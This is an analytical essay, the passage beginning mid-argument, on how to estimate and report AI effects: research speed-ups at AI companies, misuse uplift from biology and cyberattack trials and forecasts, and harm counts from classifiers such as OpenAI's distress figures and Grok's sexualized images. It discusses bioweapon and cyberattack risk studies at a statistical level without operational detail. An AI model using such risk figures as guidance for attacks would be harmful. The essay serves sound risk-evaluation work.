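The uplift barely changes because the eightfold increase in code links the other two columns. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved time out of coding, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous speed-up per hour. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved time into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. With a very different increase in code, the elasticity would affect the uplift more.

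The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.87x at 30% and 4.29x at 70%. Anthropic could probably narrow that range by asking longtime staff how they spent their days in 2024.

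The formula also counts every new line of code as equal to an old one. AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing code where a mistake would have serious consequences. When Kwa assumed a smaller speed-up for high-stakes code, the estimate fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 developer trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. The developers used much older models, so the correction may be wrong for 2026. Kwa doubts that it should be much larger, because he thinks newer models aren't much wordier than those Anthropic had in late 2025. AI already wrote most of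 Anthropic's code at that point, and output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then more than tripled.

Low-value code is harder to correct for, because nobody has measured how much of it there is. Kwa has seen METR staff generate web interfaces and project diagrams they would never have written by hand. He suggests some of this code could be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. His model already allows for some decline in value as people write more code, so subtracting all the low-value code separately could count part of that decline twice.

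Kwa's colleague Nate Rush would make larger corrections. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is about 2.5x, which gives an uplift of only 1.6x by the square-root formula. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric. The original 2.83x estimate also errs in the other direction, because AI presumably helps with more than code. If AI speeds up the rest of a researcher's work by 1.3x, the estimate rises to 3.22x. After weighing all this, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5x and thinks the true value is probably above 2x.

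### Time saved in transcripts

METR's range of 1.5x to 13x for seven of its technical staff comes from 5,305 transcripts of their work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person spent, which it estimated by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message.

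The time the tasks would have taken without AI is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody observed it. On 34 tasks that staff had also estimated, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of theirs, and usually higher. The person with the 13x result ran more than two agents at a time on average, which may have saved a lot of time or may have produced more work of little value.

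People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, which is another reason METR treats these results as soft upper bounds. One staff member labelled eight pull requests, and those they would not have written without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight without it. The bound is soft because someone might gain even more from AI on work that the transcripts don't cover, though METR thinks this is unlikely for its staff.

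The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, four times faster than without it, and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall uplift is 2.5x. But that is the uplift on the tasks the researcher does now that AI is available. If the researcher also spent half of each eight-hour day coding before AI, that earlier day's work would now take five hours, an uplift of only 1.6x. "AI makes me four times faster for half of my day" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whether they mean a day with AI or a day before it.

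A similar calculation for the whole economy shows how a large speed-up on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, which is a speed-up factor of 5. They multiplied 0.11 by ln 5 to get an output gain of roughly 17%. METR thinks even this estimate is probably too high, because the factor of 5 comes from requests that people chose to give Claude. Someone who translates a paragraph five times faster with AI may not gain as much on the rest of their translation work.

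### Asking about value instead of speed

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The speed question asked how much longer tasks would take without AI. One value question asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver *equally valuable* work without AI, and another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median speed change was 3x, but the three measures of value had medians between 1.4x and 2x.

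METR had expected AI to increase the speed of work more than its value, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it. If the website isn't important, the week's work may be hardly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

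The spread among the value questions suggests that the estimates depend on wording. METR designed two of the questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but they didn't. When asked the same question about all three dates, the median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The trend is plausible, but the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

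The answers may also be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. METR looked closely at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

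For companies that want to track their own research speed, METR recommends defining the central question more carefully and asking about value. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff, since they may be more objective than the staff themselves. Even a perfect answer would apply to individuals, not the whole company. At Anthropic, for example, code review became a bottleneck once engineers were producing much more code.

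### Give the input, the conversion and the output separately

Kwa converted his 2.83x researcher uplift into a research speedup of 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77x, using Greenblatt's exponent. This is almost the same as the 1.75x that Greenblatt calculated from Anthropic's poll. Someone who saw only those two results could easily mistake them for independent confirmation of each other.

| Input | Conversion to progress | Output |
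|---|---|---|
| 4x, from the staff poll | Unpublished | Below 2x |
| 4x, taken as serial labour acceleration | 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3 | 1.76x |
| 1.55x, Greenblatt's guess | 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3 | 1.18x |
| 2.83x, inferred from 8x more code | uplift^0.55 | 1.77x |
| 2.83x, inferred from 8x more code | 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3 | 1.51x |

The match is a coincidence, because the two calculations start from different uplifts and Kwa's omits the third of progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs. Including it lowers Kwa's estimate to 1.51x. Omitting it is reasonable if "progress" means better algorithms, but not if it means better models overall. Omitting it also lowers the uplift needed for a doubling from 5.3x to 3.5x. That difference matters when an estimate is near the threshold, as METR's later figure of about 2 for Anthropic was.

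A report should therefore give the input, the conversion and the output separately, and define each one. For Anthropic's poll, that could look like this:

- **Input:** 130 research staff gave a median of 4x for their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This is a self-report and probably too high.
- **Conversion:** progress = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3, treating the answers as serial labour acceleration. All of this is assumed, and the exponent could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.
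- **Output:** AI progress is 1.76 times as fast as without AI, or 1.34 to 2.09 times across those exponents. If the true uplift is 1.55x, the output is 1.18, with a range of 1.09 to 1.24.

The output should also make clear how much progress AI *adds*. The two ranges together run from 1.09x to 2.09x, which means 9% to 109% more progress than without AI. The top multiplier is less than twice the bottom one, but the added progress, which is what most readers care about, is about twelve times as large.

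Separating the three parts also lets readers replace a number they don't believe. A reader who trusts METR's highest median for value, 2x, more than Anthropic's poll can put 2x into the same formula and get about 1.31x. However, few of the people METR surveyed work at a leading AI company.

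## Reporting misuse uplift

Estimates of how much AI helps attackers also have an input, a conversion and an output. The input is often a trial in which some volunteers have AI and others don't. It yields the uplift *U*, here a ratio of success rates. If AI doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, the conversion to real-world harm is

added harm per year = *F* × (*U* − 1) × *t* × *a* × *H*

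| Symbol | Step | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Baseline frequency | Successful attacks per year without AI |
| *t* | Trial task to real task | Share of the trial's gain that would remain in a complete attack |
| *a* | Volunteers to actual actors | Gain for real attackers ÷ gain for the volunteers |
| *H* | Success to harm | Average harm from one successful attack |

As with research speed-ups, only the part of *U* above 1 represents an increase, so a trial that puts *U* between 1.1 and 2 leaves a tenfold range in the added harm, even before considering the other four factors. AI might also lead more people to attempt harm, which would need a separate factor.

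### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

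The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). I would give that last result limited weight, because it is one of several secondary comparisons and Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for how many they made. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

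Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model they chose after seeing the data. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. The 1.42 applies to one typical task and isn't an estimate of how much AI helps someone make a virus. For the core sequence, the model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

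### "No significant uplift" and "uplift may exceed double"

Both phrases describe this trial correctly. The first is based on a test, which found that the difference between the groups was no larger than chance could easily produce. The second is based on the top of an interval, 2.62, which is more than double. If the modelled ratio for a typical task is roughly lognormal, its published interval implies about a 13% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.

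The first phrase misleads readers who take it to mean that the trial showed AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both turned out far lower. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Odds are successes divided by failures, so at this baseline an odds ratio of 2 means about 1.9 times as many successes. The trial would therefore have missed a near-doubling about two times in three. By my calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take at least 250 people in each group.

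The second phrase misleads readers who mistake a possible value for a likely one. A fair one-sentence summary would be "5 of 76 people succeeded without AI and 4 of 77 with it, a result compatible with anything from a large reduction to a 2.6-fold increase." This summary also avoids the word "uplift", which would be odd for a ratio of 0.79. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement and doesn't specify what a study measured.

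The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on the baseline. In cell culture, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, so even a perfect assistant couldn't have raised the rate by more than a factor of 1.8. A low ratio therefore means something different on an easy task than on a hard one, which is another reason to publish both rates.

### From the laboratory to an attack

Hong and colleagues did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. They tested the other steps separately and simplified some of them. The multiplier *t* has to account for all of this, and nobody has measured it. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a rough idea of what people think it is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and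 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

After seeing the real results, the respondents considered hypothetical ones. If a repeat of the trial found 5% success without AI and 25% with it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. In the first case, the success rate increases by 400% and the risk by 133%, so the relative increase in risk is about a third of the relative increase in success. The ratio is almost the same in the second case. It reflects a judgement about *t* and *a* together, and it is lower because the survey counted accidental laboratory releases as human-caused, though help for novices might barely affect them.

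The volunteers were mostly undergraduates from around Boston. They had four hours of training in how to prompt the models and could use them only during sessions. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A determined attacker might practise more, so *a* could be above 1, but an attacker with less education might get less out of the same advice.

A trial with novices gives very little guidance on how much a model would help attackers who are already experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models as a significant help to people with basic technical training, so its assessment focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

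Part of the trial's original analysis is also out of date. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It examined one core task in which people had to choose materials and a method, then do the work by hand. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination that could have worked, while the original analysis had counted 56. Since 12 people finished, the success rate at the manual step was up to 41%, not the 21% that had made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

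With 29 people, the 95% Wilson interval around that 41% runs from 26% to 59%, and those who chose well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave bad advice at the choosing stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This calculation is crude, but an analyst who applies the 2025 ratio to a 2026 model is probably making a large assumption.

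### Trials on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the task is to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

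The models were about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so most of the contrast probably comes from the tasks and how each study measured success. The two ratios may also be different kinds of number. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement as the most extreme result on any single problem set, so 4.16 can't be a plain average of accuracy ratios. If it is an odds ratio, someone who scored 20% without AI would score about 51% with it, which is about 2.5 times as accurate. The sample was also small for such a broad result. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

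The language models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help. A more skilled user might therefore gain more from the same model than the novices did, which makes *a* harder to set.

### Developers' own uplift trials

Developers usually ask volunteers to write a plan, which experts then grade. Anthropic did this before releasing its Claude 4 models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) says that groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write their plans, some with basic internet resources and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. Outside graders then scored the plans using a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

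*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier trials, scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The groups were small, so chance could have affected these ratios a lot. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation half as large as their mean, the 95% interval around 2.53 would run from about 1.6 to 3.9.

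A ratio of rubric scores is also not a ratio of success rates, because someone who completes 60% of the required steps scores 60% and still fails. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview included an uplift trial on a virology protocol. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

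One could report that as a 35% reduction in failures. But if failures occurred independently at those average rates, the chance of making none would be 1.4% with the newer model and 0.14% with the older one, a tenfold increase. Failures probably cluster in the weaker attempts, which would change both percentages. Whether the improvement is modest or very large therefore depends on an assumption about how failures are distributed. The result also compares two models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over having no AI.

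Expert ratings are even harder to convert. *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the median rating by Anthropic's expert testers as 2 out of 4, labelled "force multiplier". The rating may be useful to people who know the scale, but it doesn't mean that an attacker is twice as likely to succeed, and it can't go into the formula.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with 527 red teams (people playing attackers) and 67 expert graders. They set their criteria in advance and did not let the graders know who had used the model. They also distinguished between how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. By their criteria, they confirmed a material uplift in only one of the four domains, although some plans in the others received expert-level ratings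 for the quality of their instructions.

The study's design measures the first kind of uplift better than the second. For revisions, the study compared each person's first-day plan, written without the model, with their second-day plan, revised with it. No group revised its plans without the model, so the difference includes any improvements people would have made on a second day anyway. In both comparisons, the "likelihood of success" is a grader's opinion of a document, so *t* still has to account for everything between a plan and an act.

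### Relative and absolute risk

Every ratio so far is a relative risk, so calculating how much harm AI adds also requires the baseline *F*. Suppose AI triples the frequency of two kinds of attack that do equal damage. Without AI, one happens about once in 1,000 years and the other about once in five. Tripling adds 0.002 attacks a year in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which is 200 times as many. Even a 10% increase in the second kind would add ten times as many attacks as tripling the first.

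The ratio is undefined for a kind of attack that doesn't happen today. Murray and colleagues faced this problem when they considered whether AI lets weak attackers go after strong targets, because the baseline number of such attacks may be zero. When the baseline is zero, only an absolute estimate, such as attacks per year, is usable.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, built models that start from benchmark scores instead of trials. The models cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, the team estimated a baseline from incident reports, case studies and security companies' data, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and had an expert review it.

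To connect the baseline to what an AI can do, the team next ranked the tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks by difficulty. Experts then estimated each factor in the scenario, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting through a given stage, assuming that attackers have an AI that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Human experts made these estimates only for ransomware attacks on small companies, and a language model simulated the experts for the other eight scenarios.

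With the best AI of late 2025, expected annual damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing had the largest relative increase. With an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the estimates were significantly higher still. None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across scenarios.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of 2025 appeared to *reduce* the damage. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to a statistical artefact. For some factors, the baseline estimate had a wide, lopsided range, and the estimate with AI had a narrower, more symmetrical one. This lowers the mean even if the median stays the same. For example, a lognormal factor with a 90% range from a tenth of its median to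 ten times its median has a mean 2.7 times the median. Narrowing that range to between a third of the median and three times the median lowers the mean to 1.25 times the median. An analyst who divided the second mean by the first would conclude that AI had cut the risk by about half, though only the width of the range had changed.

The published spread is easy to misread too. The error bars show the middle half of the with-AI estimates divided by the mean baseline estimate, so they leave out uncertainty about the baseline. For the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, the distribution was so skewed that the mean lay above the error bar. That is also the only scenario where the human and simulated experts can be compared, and their estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

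In all nine models, attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied one threat in depth, malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, like the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about 2026 under two scenarios. In the first, AI made no further progress. In the second, a frontier model that anyone could download, and that had no safeguards, enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest technical part within three months.

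| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the AI capability | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 | 29 points |
| Superforecasters: the same | About 5% | 15% | 3 | 10 points |
| Experts: expected damage from all such attacks | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 | $52 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 | $23 billion |

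The ratios are fairly close to each other, but the baselines are much less certain. Two such attacks have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti use them to estimate a historical average of around $1 billion a year. They find the survey's baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. If the historical baseline and the ratios in the last two rows are right, the AI capability would add between $2 billion and $4 billion a year, rather than $23 billion to $52 billion. Their own risk model, which multiplies attackers' capability, willingness and damage, gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

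Much of the survey's high baseline comes from very unlikely events. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in a year. That one answer adds between $0.95 billion, which is about the historical average, and $9.5 billion to the expected annual damage. I doubt that anyone can distinguish a probability of 0.095% from one of 0.01% for such an event, but the difference changes the total by between $0.85 billion and $8.5 billion.

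Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the 90% intervals in the risk model span one to two orders of magnitude. Halstead, the experts and the superforecasters mostly agreed within a factor of ten, but this is weaker support than it appears because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering. All the figures with AI are also conditional on the capability existing and attackers being able to get it. The actual risk for a given year is the conditional figure multiplied by the chance that this condition is met. Halstead and Righetti think it had not been met when they wrote, but they can't rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet it.

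### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

For biological risk, the most cited figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question referred to 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

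"Five times the risk" and "1.2 percentage points more risk" both describe the change accurately. Since each epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, the increase also equals at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a smaller increase in probability but far more expected deaths. Its scenario is that AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen of a certain complexity by 10 percentage points, and also shows significant results in a study of operational planning. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase the paper equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

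If those deaths correspond to the 0.5-percentage-point increase, the average epidemic would kill about two million people. The survey's question sets only a minimum of 100,000 deaths, so most of the gap between 1,200 and 10,000 comes from *H*, the harm per success. Neither number is much evidence of which group considers AI more dangerous.

The disagreement about the baseline is larger than the effect of AI in either estimate. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the annual outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Learning that AI had not helped novices complete the core laboratory tasks lowered the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those medians alone don't show how far apart the respondents were.

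### The charge of false precision

Critics of such estimates can point to a forecast that was later checked. Before the laboratory trial ended, Parry and colleagues' median respondent predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The respondents were predicting a defined outcome of an experiment already under way, which is much easier than estimating how many people would attempt a biological attack. If their forecast for novices with AI was five times the actual rate, decimal places in an estimate of attempted attacks are meaningless.

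Halstead and Righetti accept that numbers can seem more precise than they are, and ask readers to treat theirs as guides to the order of magnitude. They still prefer explicit estimates to qualitative judgement alone, and their results provide one good reason. The groups roughly agreed on the total damage but disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause it. That disagreement would have stayed hidden without separate numbers for each kind of attacker, and it matters because safeguards that stop amateurs may not stop states.

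Describing uplift in words also leaves its size unclear. According to *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader could take that to mean that the chance of success rises by 20% or that it rises tenfold. Giving the multiplier as a range from 1.2 to 10 would look embarrassingly imprecise, but it would at least show the reader how much remains unknown.

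I think the case for quantifying misuse uplift is stronger than the case against it, if the numbers are rounded and reported with their baselines. Murray and colleagues suggest that their results, though not ready for direct use in decisions, can already help set priorities among risks. I would be more cautious about using them this way, because differences in the width of the ranges were enough to make AI appear to reduce risk in some of their scenarios.

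Predicting rates accurately and predicting their ratio accurately may also be different skills. The virologists' median predictions for the laboratory trial were the furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. Those predictions still imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues' model later estimated for the core tasks. The superforecasters' predictions of 8% and 16% were much closer to the actual rates but imply a doubling. The trial's interval includes both ratios, so it can't show which group was right about the uplift.

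## Scaling a harm rate from a sample to a population

AI-enabled epidemics haven't happened, so forecasters have to guess how often they might. By contrast, some chatbot users show signs of distress every week, and the company that runs the chatbot has the transcripts. The total is still hard to estimate because the affected share is tiny and the number of users is huge. With 800 million users, an error of 0.05 percentage points in that share changes the total by 400,000 people.

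### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many of ChatGPT's weekly users and messages show possible signs of three problems. It gave only percentages, so the last column below multiplies the user percentages by 800 million users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
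| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gets its headline figure from the same multiplication, applied to suicide. The percentages describe what people write, and a possible sign of psychosis in a message doesn't establish a diagnosis or show that ChatGPT caused harm.

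Adding up the last column gives nearly 3 million people, which is too many because some users show more than one kind of sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Because of rounding, the smallest number, 0.01% of messages, could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

A yearly total would need another assumed multiplier. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and about 62 million if they were different people every week.

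OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It published no intervals and no error rates for its detection system, and it didn't say whether it had corrected the percentages for the system's mistakes. It said it accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss too many real cases.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

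Two error rates connect the share of users that a classifier flags to the true share. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of all other cases that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is therefore

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

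Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users and has 80% sensitivity.

| False positive rate | True rate | People among 800 million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.125% | 1 million | 67% |
| 0.10% | 0.063% | 500,000 | 33% |
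| 0.14% | 0.0125% | 100,000 | 7% |

Even the worst of these classifiers correctly classifies 99.86% of the users who aren't in crisis, yet moving from the second row to the last reduces the estimated total by a factor of ten. At a false positive rate of 0.15% the estimate would be zero, and above that it would be negative, a sign that an input is wrong or the sample is too small.

Errors in sensitivity distort the total less here. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, halving the sensitivity to 40% doubles the total to 2 million. The false positive rate is also hard to measure precisely. If a company runs its classifier on 10,000 users known not to be in crisis and flags five, the estimated rate is 0.05%. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%, which is compatible with 330,000 to 1.3 million people in crisis.

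Checking the flags takes much less work. The share of flags that are right, called precision, can replace the false positive rate, as it did in the full chatbot formula. The true rate is then the flagged rate times precision, divided by sensitivity. If reviewers read 300 flagged cases and find that 200 are genuine, the precision is 67%, with an interval of about 61% to 72%. With the sensitivity still fixed at 80%, the total is between 920,000 and 1.08 million. Reading 300 flagged cases therefore narrows the range far more than testing 10,000 ordinary users. The company still has to estimate the sensitivity, which requires finding cases that the classifier missed.

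Precision is a poor number to borrow from another chatbot, because it depends on how common the harm is. Suppose the classifier in the second row, whose flags are right 67% of the time, is used on a chatbot where crises are a tenth as common. It would flag about 0.06% of users, and only 17% of those flags would be right. An analyst who assumed 67% would overestimate the number of people in crisis by a factor of four. Borrowing the sensitivity and false positive rate instead would give the right answer, provided the classifier works equally well on the new users' writing.

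The error rate must also have the same unit as the flagged rate. At a false positive rate of 0.001% per message, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of at least one false alarm that week. If every user sent that many, false alarms could account for two thirds of a flagged rate of 0.15% of users per week. Heavy users would also be more likely to appear in the count because they write more.

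Relative changes are less sensitive to some of these errors. OpenAI estimated that an update to its model cut undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If a grader catches the same share of bad responses before and after an update, that share cancels when an analyst divides one rate by the other. False alarms don't cancel, so if the true rate fell from 1% to 0.2% and the grader also wrongly flagged 0.5% of good responses, an 80% reduction would look like 53%. The comparison fails if the new model makes mistakes that the grader doesn't recognise.

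### Grok's three million images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's counts and totals. The press reports gave no interval, but readers can calculate one for sampling error from the counts.

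| Category | Images in the sample | Estimated total | 95% interval, sampling error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized, adults and children | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualized, likely children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X. One more image of a child in the sample would have added that many to the second total, so its last three digits mean very little. CCDH's estimate of one such image every 41 seconds is equally uncertain, and the true interval could be anywhere from 34 to 50 seconds.

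The classifier adds more uncertainty to the larger total than the sampling does. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Correcting the total for classifier error requires separate figures for precision and recall. An F1 score of 95% could mean perfect precision and 90.5% recall, in which case the classifier missed images and the true total is 3.3 million. If the two figures are reversed, the true total is 2.7 million. This range is about ten times as wide as the sampling interval, and it assumes that the F1 score applies to the "sexualized" label and to a similar mix of images.

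CCDH checked the images of children by hand, which removed false alarms but didn't recover images that the classifier missed. Classifier error therefore probably makes the total for that category too low.

The estimate also depends on how "sexualized" is defined. The definition quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* includes photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH didn't analyse the prompts or the original photographs. CCDH therefore couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a real photograph, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the person had consented.

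Some later reports omit these limits. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) calls all of the images deepfakes in its headline. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG), describes the 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material. That is a legal category, and CCDH's definition doesn't establish that every image belongs in it.

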